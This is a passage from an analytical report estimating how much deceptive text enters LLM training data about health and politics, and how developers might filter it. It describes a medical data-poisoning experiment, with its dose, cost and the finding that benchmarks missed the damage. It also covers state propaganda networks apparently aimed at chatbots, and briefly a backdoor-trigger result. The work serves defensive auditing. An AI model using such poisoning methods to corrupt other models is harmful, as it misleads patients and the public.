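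Larger audits have looked for other problems. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) analysed 3 million pages from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb, and classed 4.1 per cent of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, more than half of them for sexual content. Illegal activities accounted for 0.82 per cent of pages and ideological harm for 0.24 per cent. An audit of this kind could easily class a politely written advertisement for a useless cure as clean.

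Developers of medical models have found commercial material in health text. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), the report on one such model, says health and wellness advertisements were so common in its web data that the developers reduced the advertisements' share. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, filtered three French text collections for medical content. Less than a tenth of each collection remained, and this text mixed scientific papers and clinical guidelines with wellness blogs and commercial pages. Neither team reports how much of the commercial text was false.

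The filters that Huang and colleagues used could leave the proportion of false text unchanged. They scored each document for educational quality and for medical-term density, the share of its characters that belong to medical terms. A supplement seller's misleading page would score well on both if it was clearly written and used plenty of medical vocabulary. Keeping only documents with high scores on both measures raised the performance of a model trained on them from 45 to 81 out of 100. But the tests involved recognising medical terms and sorting texts by specialty, which a model can learn from false text as well as from true text.

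The team also had a language model rewrite documents in denser medical prose, with instructions to preserve their meaning and invent no facts. These instructions guard against new errors, but the rewrites would also keep any false claims in the originals. Filtering can also remove honest health text. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that C4's filters disproportionately excluded certain kinds of content, some of it related to health. If those filters removed honest health pages more often than deceptive ones, they raised the corruption rate.

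### Poisoning a medical model

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team at New York University tested how a small amount of false medical text would affect a model. The team used The Pile, an open training collection that includes medical papers from PubMed as well as web text. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents.

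The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and substituted them for some of the real text before training. They first replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant text in one field, and the resulting models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects. They then replaced less text and focused on vaccines. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* reports that the smallest replacement, one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent), raised harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

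The effect at that dose is hard to judge because neither TechSpot nor Tangermann gives the error rate for an unpoisoned model. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. If the 4.8 per cent increase describes the same answers and is relative, an unpoisoned model would have been wrong almost 7 per cent of the time, and the effect would be minor. If the increase is in percentage points, the unpoisoned rate would have been only a little over 2 per cent, and the effect would be serious.

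The dose was also larger as a share of text on vaccines than as a share of the whole corpus. The 60 topics had 14 million references, or about 233,000 each on average. Two thousand articles are almost 1 per cent of that average, though vaccines presumably had more references than most topics. As in the experiments on false beliefs described earlier, the share of text on the topic probably matters more than the share of the whole corpus.

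The team calculated that the same attack on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the amount of false text needed grows in proportion to the training set. If the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data, as Graf and colleagues' results for company preferences suggest, fewer articles might be enough.

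Standard tests didn't reveal the damage, as the poisoned models did about as well as normal ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. Benchmarks cover medicine broadly, so a model could get a few more vaccine questions wrong without much change in its overall score. TechSpot also reports that neither changing the prompts nor instruction training fixed the problem. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction training removed most of a planted preference between companies, so whether the effects of planted text persist may depend on its content and form.

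NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre, describes a check that the team developed for catching false answers. Software picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and compares the stated relationships between them with a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts, such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content from poisoned models.

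NYU Langone gives no false-alarm rate, and if harmful answers are rare, even a low rate could make most of the flags wrong. A true finding too recent to be in the graph could also be flagged as false. The same method could in principle check web pages before training, but it would have the same weaknesses and would not show why a page was wrong.

This experiment measures how vulnerable models are to false text, not how much of it the web contains. If health makes up about 4.5 per cent of a corpus's text, planted articles amounting to 0.001 per cent of the whole corpus are only one part in 4,500 of its health text. The false share of real web text about health is very probably higher. But real errors are spread over many topics and often contradict one another, whereas the planted articles in this test all concerned vaccines.

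### False text that looks scholarly

Some fabricated medical text takes the form of research papers. Businesses called paper mills write fake studies and sell places on the author list, usually to people who need publications for a degree, job or promotion. Their income depends on how institutions reward publication rather than on what patients will pay for a treatment. A paper mill may therefore produce many studies of an obscure molecule that nobody sells, and the price of health ads would not help predict which subjects its papers cover.

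Fake research papers are likely to survive filtering better than any other kind of false health text. They have the vocabulary, structure and references of real research, so they should score well on measures of educational quality and medical-term density. They may also enter a corpus through a collection of journal articles that its developers trust. A journal can retract a fake paper, but copies saved before the retraction carry no warning. Retracted papers are still among the easier kinds of false text to find, because developers can compare their collections with lists of retractions, but fake papers that nobody has detected are much harder to find.

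Published research also contains honest errors. TechSpot notes that PubMed includes papers recommending treatments and tests that better evidence has since superseded. A model could learn outdated advice from these papers, but they don't count towards the corruption rate because nobody wrote them to deceive.

### Sellers, campaigners and believers

The payoff hypothesis applies most directly to people who sell remedies. The higher the margin on a supplement, the more false pages its seller can afford to publish. A campaigner against vaccination may publish just as much without selling anything, and will probably publish more when a new vaccine or an outbreak is in the news. A patient who sincerely recommends a useless diet on a blog earns nothing from it. All three can make the same claims, and a seller may copy a campaigner's article to attract customers.

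Links to a shop or an affiliate programme can help to distinguish sellers from campaigners, though campaigners may also sell books or supplements. The distinction matters because the two best-known examples of health misinformation, about vaccines and 5G, are poor tests of whether profit drives deception. If a corpus contained a lot of anti-vaccine text and little false advertising for supplements, health would be heavily corrupted, but the price of remedies couldn't predict it.

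A better test would compare topics within health, because Google's stricter standard and a corpus builder's filters apply to all of them. At GlavMed, one of the drug-selling programmes whose records leaked, erectile dysfunction products earned far more than heart medicines. If profit drives deception, sellers' pages should make up a larger share of the text about erectile dysfunction than of the text about heart disease. Campaigners' pages and honest mistakes shouldn't follow the same pattern. An auditor could test this with a few thousand labelled pages on each topic.

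### What chatbots say about health

Tests of chatbots provide only indirect evidence about training data. In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance (HealthDay, 2026). Two experts rated 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 per cent highly problematic.

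The researchers deliberately chose subjects prone to misinformation, so their finding that half the answers were problematic may not hold for health questions in general. They tested the chatbots in February 2025, and the companies have since released much stronger models. A problematic answer could come from false training text, a web search or the model making something up, and the ratings don't show which. People also may not do better without a chatbot. Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information* reports that AI may be more accurate than search engines on vaccines, although one of the researchers it quotes cautions that language models are not yet fully reliable.

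### More or less corrupted than expected

Spam was far more common in searches about prescription drugs than ad prices would suggest. The narrower prediction based on net payoff fits much better, because unlicensed sellers earned a lot per visit, faced almost no licensed competition and could use the search rankings of hacked sites. This is only moderate support, because the prediction was partly based on a 2006 finding by Wang and colleagues that drugs were the most heavily spammed of ten subjects.

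Moore and colleagues studied trending search terms and found that health results contained slightly fewer ad-filled sites and less malware than average, although health ads were fairly expensive.

No one has yet measured how much of the health text in training corpora is deliberately deceptive, so the rate could be higher or lower than the payoff from deception would suggest. Crude drug spam probably makes up little of what survives filtering. Well-written promotion of supplements and other remedies is a greater concern, because it can be very profitable and the usual filters are unlikely to remove it.

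## Politics

Politics is a hard case for a predictor based on ad prices. News ads were among the cheapest in 2011, so the predictor would rank political text among the cleanest, but some of that text has sponsors who don't need it to earn money.

### Who pays for political falsehood

A publisher who sells advertising can profit from a false story about a politician if it draws more readers than a true one. Ads sell for less on news pages than on pages about loans, so an invented scandal needs a larger audience to earn as much, but it may well get one during an election. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than 100 sites about the US election for the advertising money, and some of their most widely shared stories were false. Publishers like these depend on readers, so their output should rise before an election and fall after it.

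Partisan groups rely mostly on their members' unpaid work. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cites an investigation into Wikipedia by the Anti-Defamation League, an advocacy group. The League concluded that at least 30 editors had worked together to manipulate coverage of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Ad prices and government budgets would not predict such volunteer work by either side.

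States can pay for far more text than anyone reads. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that French investigators call Portal Kombat. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, describes hundreds of news aggregators that rely heavily on machine translation and have targeted more than 80 countries and regions. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Yet one of its sites, devoted to NATO, drew only about 1,000 visitors a month. At the 2011 advertising rates for news, that many visitors would have been worth about $12.

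An advertising-funded publisher stops adding pages when the next one would lose money. A state can continue until it has spent its budget, so the number of pages depends on that budget and the cost of each page. If copying and translating an article costs one cent, 3.6 million articles cost $36,000. The people who run a state-funded network may also care more about volume than results, because a count of articles is easy to show a sponsor. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, write that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

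### Propaganda as a kind of spam

In a paper from the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval*, Metaxas and DeStefano matched web spam techniques with propaganda techniques that analysts had catalogued around the start of the Second World War. They wrote that spammers' motives are usually commercial but can be political or religious. Keyword stuffing corresponds to "glittering generalities", attractive words that a propagandist attaches to an idea without evidence. A link farm corresponds to the "bandwagon", which gives the impression that everyone already agrees. Links from sites that earned their reputation on an unrelated subject correspond to testimonials, in which famous people endorse things they know little about.

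Metaxas and DeStefano also proposed a way to find a deceptive site's supporters. A user names a site they distrust, and a program follows its incoming links up to three steps back and keeps the sites that connect to it by at least two separate routes. Starting from one untrustworthy health site, the program found 1,307 sites and kept 228. An evaluator classed 74 per cent of a sample of the kept sites as untrustworthy and 2 per cent as trustworthy.

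They didn't test the method on political sites, where people would disagree about which site to start from. "One person's gospel is another's political propaganda," they wrote, and they left that choice to the user. An auditor comparing subject areas can't leave it to each user, because the comparison needs one definition for everybody. People agree more easily on who wrote a political text than on whether it is fair, and the best measurement of political text in a training corpus counts it by origin.

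### Government scripts in Chinese training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. They used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, one of the corpora in which other researchers had measured gambling spam. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article that human readers would generally suspect copying.

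About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3.28 to 23.98 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

This is close to the comparison needed to test the payoff hypothesis, since it measures several topics in one corpus by one method. It also contradicts the ranking by ad price, because articles about Central Committee plenums earn little from advertising. But the percentages are not corruption rates, since a scripted article may accurately report the date of a meeting, and Xuexi Qiangguo is openly an official source. The clearest deception is a newspaper presenting a government script as its own reporting. Waight and colleagues also chose keywords for topics they expected the state to control heavily, so the figures show how high the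 share can go rather than the average for politics.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, where people may have copied them without meaning to mislead anyone. An auditor who searched only for official sites would have missed most of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes such a search, which matched web addresses and found 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb corpora. If state-written text spreads in other countries as it does in China, the total is much larger. State ownership doesn't make an article deceptive, however. FDD, for example, regards the BBC as state-funded but editorially independent.

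Waight and colleagues also gave Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further training on scripted articles and compared its answers with those of the original model. After 6,400 articles, the retrained model's answer was the more favourable of the two to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when the question was in Chinese. Unscripted state-controlled news and random CulturaX documents had the same effect, but weaker. The effect of scripted articles in ordinary pretraining would probably be much smaller, because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and the articles came last in its training, as in the bushfire experiment.

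### State operations in Common Crawl

A model can learn from propaganda only if a crawler saves it in readable form. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) searched Common Crawl for several state operations and tested whether a model had memorised their text.

| Material | What Common Crawl held | Could the model recite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
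| RT article on biological laboratories, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| RRN, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
| A press release on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, almost word for word |

The number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl has grown strikingly but is still small. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so 40,000 would be 0.002 per cent of one crawl. The site was growing much faster than Common Crawl's collection of it. Its owners publish a sitemap, a list of pages that helps crawlers copy a site, whereas many reputable news sites now turn crawlers away. DFRLab predicts that the pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on issues that matter to Russian foreign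 policy. That prediction is too confident when we don't know how many of the pages pass developers' filters or how many honest pages cover the same issues. DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model, but that finding concerned a hidden trigger, which no honest text contradicts.

Researchers tested whether the base model of Llama 3.1 had memorised an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a Kremlin falsehood about biological laboratories in Ukraine. They gave the 405-billion-parameter model the article's opening sentence and compared its continuation with the real one. A base model only continues the text it receives, while a chatbot's later training can hide what it memorised. The continuation contained a long exact match, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, so a copy of the article was almost certainly in the model's training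 data.

The match doesn't show that Llama was trained on the copies in Common Crawl. Meta removes duplicates before training, so reprints on other sites may have mattered more than the 17 copies. The match also doesn't show that the model would repeat the falsehood if asked about the laboratories, because a model that can reproduce an article may also have learned from pages that refute it.

A model's failure to recite a page is even harder to interpret. Models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, so 10,000 different RRN pages could have influenced Llama even if it can't recite any of them. Common Crawl can archive pages without a developer training on them, and DFRLab takes the failure as evidence of this, but the test can't show that it happened with the RRN pages.

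Llama's training data also ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Pravda text has reached any model. Newer chatbots can't easily provide that evidence, because their developers seldom release base models of that size.

Waight and colleagues ran a version of the test on 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of Chinese state text and, for comparison, 993 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. Messing, a co-author, repeated the test in 2026 and found that current models complete far more of the phrases.

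The Glassbridge result depended on web design. Glassbridge articles load through scripts, as most web advertisements do, so Common Crawl holds only empty pages for them. Press releases on the same sites use ordinary pages. Llama reproduced a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoting a documentary about the Iraq War, as well as the phone numbers of PR firms. Articles and press releases on the same network can therefore have very different survival rates for a reason unrelated to what the sponsor paid or hoped to gain.

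### Grooming and data voids

The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in February 2025 that the Pravda network appeared to target chatbots rather than people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The project called this tactic "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's narratives in 33 per cent of their answers.

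Alyukov and colleagues offered another explanation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. When little honest text exists on a topic, a gap known as a data void, a chatbot that searches the web may cite a Pravda page because it finds nothing better. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding the full list of them, and counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

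In April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in English, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
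|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Five specific claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The pattern supports the idea that chatbots cite Pravda mainly when they have few other sources. But it rests on only 13 questions, and repeating a question tests a chatbot's consistency without adding another topic. A shortage of sources also doesn't easily explain one of FDD's examples. When asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, a subject news organisations cover heavily, Claude cited Pravda, although no Pravda page appeared in Google's first 100 results for the same question.

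Data voids are weak evidence against deliberate grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming should affect answers to all kinds of questions, but a sensible propagandist would concentrate on topics with little competition, and could even create a void by inventing a story that nobody has yet rebutted. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. The network's enormous output and tiny audience suggest that its owners want machines to read it, and the chatbots' answers show how often this works.

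All four chatbots in the Harvard study could search the web, so a citation shows only that a page was available when the user asked. Neither the 5 per cent nor NewsGuard's 33 per cent measures how much Pravda text was in a training set.

### Audits that rely on live search

Later audits have a similar limitation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the US and EU have sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes the results. FDD asked three chatbots about Taiwan and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

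| Audit | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Endorsed the fake group's claims or treated them as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in The Odessa Journal | Cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources | about 18% |
| NewsGuard, in Meduza | Repeated the Pravda network's narratives | 33% |
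| FDD | Cited any state-aligned outlet | 57% |

Much of the spread in results comes from the definitions. FDD counts Al Jazeera as state-aligned, and that outlet alone appeared for 52 per cent of the questions. Demos chose lurid claims that mainstream media had no reason to cover, such as a story about soldiers' bodies in meat products. OpenAI said Demos had tested a retired OpenAI model through a service for developers, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT.

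Differences within an audit are more useful. In the Institute's tests, questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO led chatbots to Kremlin-linked sources 28.5 per cent of the time, according to The Insider. For questions about war crimes and refugees, the figure was 10 per cent or less. The rate therefore varied nearly threefold by topic, even within one war. The language of the question mattered much less, but all five languages tested were Western European and had plenty of independent journalism.

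### Does the language change the answer?

Language matters more when a government controls most of what people publish in it. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, note that Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine risk up to 15 years in prison. Suppose that a topic has 100 deceptive state pages and 300 independent ones, all equally likely to enter a corpus. Deceptive pages then make up 25 per cent of the pages collected. If a law deters people from publishing 200 of the independent pages, the share rises to 50 per cent, even though the state has published nothing new.

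Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared the answers without knowing the original language of each, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they did so about half the time. GPT-3.5 couldn't search the web, so the difference must come from its training, but the comparison alone can't separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese writing.

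The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in that language than in English. When Messing repeated this with current models and 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. This strong correlation makes press freedom a promising predictor, but it predicts the slant of answers, which is only indirectly related to the amount of deceptive text.

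*Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29 per cent of its answers in Russian, while its answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate. The audit, by the Policy Genome project, had only seven questions, so the figure presumably represents two answers and is less precise than it looks. In the same audit, Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, gave a correct answer in English about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal. Evidently, Alice had the right information and something added after training suppressed it.

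A model adapted for a country's language may not favour that country's position in political disputes. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three models that other developers had adapted from it. For ten disputes, such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation, it asked each model for the probability that the well-documented position was right rather than the Kremlin's. On detailed questions in Russian, the average was 78 per cent for Saiga, which was adapted for Russian, 70 per cent for the unadapted Gemma, and 50.5 per cent for Lapa, which was adapted for Ukrainian.

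Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's Russian training text included more rebuttals of Kremlin claims, while Lapa's contained little political argument, but they didn't examine either collection. The probabilities are also erratic. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a separate Ukrainian nation was much stronger, then assigned that position a probability of 35 per cent. It assigned 75 per cent when the question was shorter and more conversational. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the text in a language directly instead of assuming it reflects the government's line.

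### What to add to the predictor

A predictor based only on how much money a page can earn fails for politics. It works reasonably well for advertising-funded publishers, whose income depends on readers, but it assigns almost no value to the Pravda network or to a scripted article about a party congress. A broader measure that included political gain might still work if an auditor estimated the gains in advance.

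A sponsor's budget is a starting point for estimating how much deceptive text it will fund, and governments publish some of what they spend on state media. However, budgets will become less informative as writing gets cheaper. If a few tens of thousands of dollars can buy millions of translated articles, almost any government can afford them, so its willingness to publish them matters more than its wealth.

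The amount of honest text is probably the more useful addition, and auditors should measure it separately for each topic and language. They could count the pages from independent outlets that a crawler can collect. That count would reflect both censorship and the growing number of publishers that block crawlers. FDD cites a study that found that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles.

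These additions lead to predictions that could be tested with existing data. State-written text should make up a larger share of documents about a government in languages where the press is less free, and the difference between languages should be much smaller for documents about football or the weather. The matching method that worked for Chinese could find copies on other sites, using the 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb as the reference collection. People who know each country would then need to read a sample of the matches to judge how many were deceptive.

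## Filtering training data by subject area

Developers can use expected corruption rates to decide how strictly to filter each subject. Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of corrupted pages and 10 per cent of honest ones, and a developer applies it to two subjects with 1,000 pages each.

| | 2% corrupted at first | 20% corrupted at first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pages removed | 18 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
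| Honest pages removed | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| Corruption rate afterwards | 0.23% | 2.7% |
| Honest pages lost per corrupted page removed | 5.4 | 0.44 |

After filtering, the more corrupted subject still has 12 times the share of corrupted pages that the cleaner one has. To reduce its share to 0.23 per cent without removing more honest pages, the filter would have to catch 99.2 per cent of the corrupted ones. Filtering the cleaner subject is worthwhile only if a corrupted page does more than 5.4 times as much harm as an honest page does good.

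In general, a developer should remove a page when

chance it is corrupted × damage if it is > chance it is honest × value if it is

When this filter flags a page, the chance that the page is corrupted is 16 per cent in the cleaner subject and 69 per cent in the dirtier one. The same flag can therefore justify removing a page in one subject but not in the other, so a single threshold for the whole corpus is wrong.

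### Where to spend reviewers' time

People can read only a tiny fraction of a corpus, so developers need a way to rank subjects for review. A simple one is

priority = corruption rate × harm per error × how often users ask

The figures in this example are invented.

| Subject | Corruption rate | Harm per error | Questions per 1,000 | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplements | 5% | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
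| Code for cryptocurrency trading | 2% | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Online casinos | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Celebrity news | 5% | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |

Casinos have by far the most corrupted text but rank third, because few users ask about them and a wrong answer does little harm. A simple classifier can also filter out most casino spam. The formula ranks subjects by the harm that corruption causes. It doesn't account for how much of that harm an hour of review would prevent, so a developer should also consider how quickly reviewers can recognise deception in each subject.

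The corruption rates should come from an audit wherever one exists. Before an audit, estimates of net payoff can help a developer decide which subjects to audit first. The harm scores are judgements, and the trading code would rank first here if its score were four times as high.

### What each check can catch

| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site blocklist | Known deceptive sites | New sites, and planted pages on reputable ones | Keeping the list current |
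| Credibility score for each site | Unlisted sites that resemble known bad ones | Planted pages on reputable sites | Low scores for some small, honest sites |
| Quality threshold for each topic | Junk text | Well-written lies | Labelling samples from each topic |
| Separate handling of comments | Planted comments | Anything the site's owner wrote | Losing honest discussion |
| Comparison of snapshots | Hacked pages and sites with new owners | Pages that were deceptive from the start | Matching several copies of each page |
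| Claim check against a trusted reference | Statements that the reference contradicts | Misleading pages with no false statement | Computing time, and false alarms on new findings |
| Check of web addresses | Links to known scams | Scams that nobody has reported | False alarms on pages that warn about scams |

Blocklists are easy to apply but cover little of the web. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) labelled posts on the social network X by matching their links against lists of low-credibility sites and mainstream news outlets. This method covered only about 2.2 per cent of the posts, though many of the others may have contained no link. The low-credibility list combines lists from fact-checkers, news organisations and Wikipedia, so it probably covers political sites better than supplement shops. *CRED-1* (2026) merges public lists automatically and scores each site without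 human labelling. This makes a list easier to maintain, but the merged list will probably still lack sites on subjects that the original lists covered poorly.

### Credibility scores for sites

Scoring every site could cover those that no list mentions. TrustRank, the 2004 method described earlier, spreads scores along links from a few hand-picked reputable sites. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a site's credibility from its links and text. They used monthly maps of 45 to 51 million sites built from Common Crawl, so developers using the same archive could match the scores to its pages. The table shows how well the models sorted sites into credible and not credible in December 2024.

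| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the same answer for every site) | 53% |
| Links | 69% |
| Text | 73% |
| Links and text | 84% |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 85% |

About 98 per cent of the 662,575 labelled sites came from collections made for detecting phishing, in which a fake site imitates a real one to steal passwords, so the results provide little evidence about misinformation. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1 per cent on the full test set, which was also mostly phishing. A more relevant test used news sites that experts had rated from 0 to 1. The best model's predictions were off by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.167 for giving every site the average rating.

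Even 85 per cent accuracy is too low for automatic removal in a subject with few deceptive sites. If 20 of 1,000 sites are deceptive and the model correctly classifies 85 per cent of each kind, it will flag 17 deceptive sites and 147 honest ones. The model's scores are more useful for choosing which sites people should check.

Models that rely on links alone also go out of date quickly. One trained on October's data was correct for 73 per cent of sites in October but 47.5 per cent in November, whereas a model that also used text stayed at about 81 per cent. Only 19 per cent of the links found over three months appeared in all three. A developer using TrustRank can recalculate the scores for each new crawl from the same trusted sites and needs no examples of deceptive ones. But TrustRank gives an honest site a score of zero if no chain of links leads to it from a trusted site. Kondrup and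 colleagues' models can assess such a site by its text, although the team left out sites with fewer than three links.

Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same sites. Both score whole sites, so a scammer's instructions on GitHub would get GitHub's good score.

### Thresholds for each topic

*Olmo 3* already sets a separate threshold for each of its 24 topics. It divides each topic into 20 tiers by quality score and uses a curve to set how often the model reads the pages in each tier. One example curve discards the bottom 40 per cent and repeats the top 5 per cent seven times, the maximum allowed. Each topic's curve depends on how much text is needed from it, not on its corruption rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system with 20 tiers and compares quality classifiers by how efficiently models learn from the text each classifier rates highly.

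Repeating high-scoring pages in training can make corruption worse if deceptive pages score well. Olmo 3's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things simply. A supplement seller's clear explanation of a false cure could easily reach the top tier. Suppose 5 per cent of top-tier pages are deceptive, as are 1 per cent of the other pages the developer keeps. If the model trains on every remaining page once, 1.3 per cent of what it trains on is deceptive. If it trains on the top tier seven times, this rises to 2.6 per cent.

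A developer could avoid this by having people label a few hundred pages from each tier of the riskiest topics before deciding which tiers to repeat. At 300 pages per tier, people would label 6,000 pages per topic. Developers can also divide topics by format, for example to filter health product pages more strictly than health research. Wettig and colleagues showed that selecting pages by both topic and format works alongside quality filtering.

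### Comments, changes and addresses

Graf and colleagues suggest three remedies for planted comments but tested none of them. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare crawls to find newly added comments. The team estimates that fewer than 1 per cent of crawled pages accept comments without an account, so giving those pages less weight would sacrifice little data. Removing all comments would discard more, including readers' corrections of misleading articles.

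Comparing crawls could also reveal, for example, that a school's site now advertises a casino. But this works only for pages the crawler has visited more than once, and just 49 per cent of the sites in Kondrup and colleagues' three monthly maps appeared in all three. Honest pages also change often, so a change of subject is a better warning sign than a change of wording.

Removing duplicates can destroy evidence that several sites published the same article. Olmo 3's developers keep only the newest of several near-identical pages. If a campaign publishes an article on 84 sites, only one copy may remain when developers look for suspicious sites. Developers should therefore record which sites published an article before they delete the copies.

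General safety filters mostly miss frauds that change one line of an otherwise useful page. A better way to find them is to have software look up every web address and phone number in lists of known scams. Developers should repeat the check before each training run, because someone may have reported a scam since the crawler saved the page. If the rest of the page is sound, they can delete the address or number and keep the text.

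A page that warns people about a scam may contain the same address as the scam. *Towards Safer Pretraining* handles a similar problem with a classifier that distinguishes pages discussing a harm from harmful pages. A filter for deception would need to make the same distinction.

Claim checks, such as the medical one described earlier, are the only checks in the table that test whether statements are true. They work much better for drug doses than for broker recommendations, which have no agreed reference to check against.

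### Telling the model where text came from

A developer can label the source of doubtful text instead of removing it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports an early test of this with artificial data. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored much less of the useful text. Adding a special marker to the useful text reduced the loss, even without an explanation of what the marker meant.

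Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with real web pages. They put the site's name before each page for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 50 per cent more text. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent, but a standard model trained on more text reached 37.8. The model answered 60.9 per cent of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt put a trivia site's name before the question, and 53.6 per cent when it put the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

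*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses matched a standard model with 40 per cent less text. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, got the same saving from a detailed quality score, but none from a score with only three grades. Combining addresses with detailed scores was no better than using either alone. A "trusted" or "untrusted" label might therefore be too coarse to help, although the scores in that study measured educational value rather than honesty.

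Faster learning doesn't mean a model will discount false claims from bad sources. The most direct evidence on whether models do this comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023). The researchers further trained a pretrained model on statements marked with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. When the model later trained on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small, and the data was artificial.

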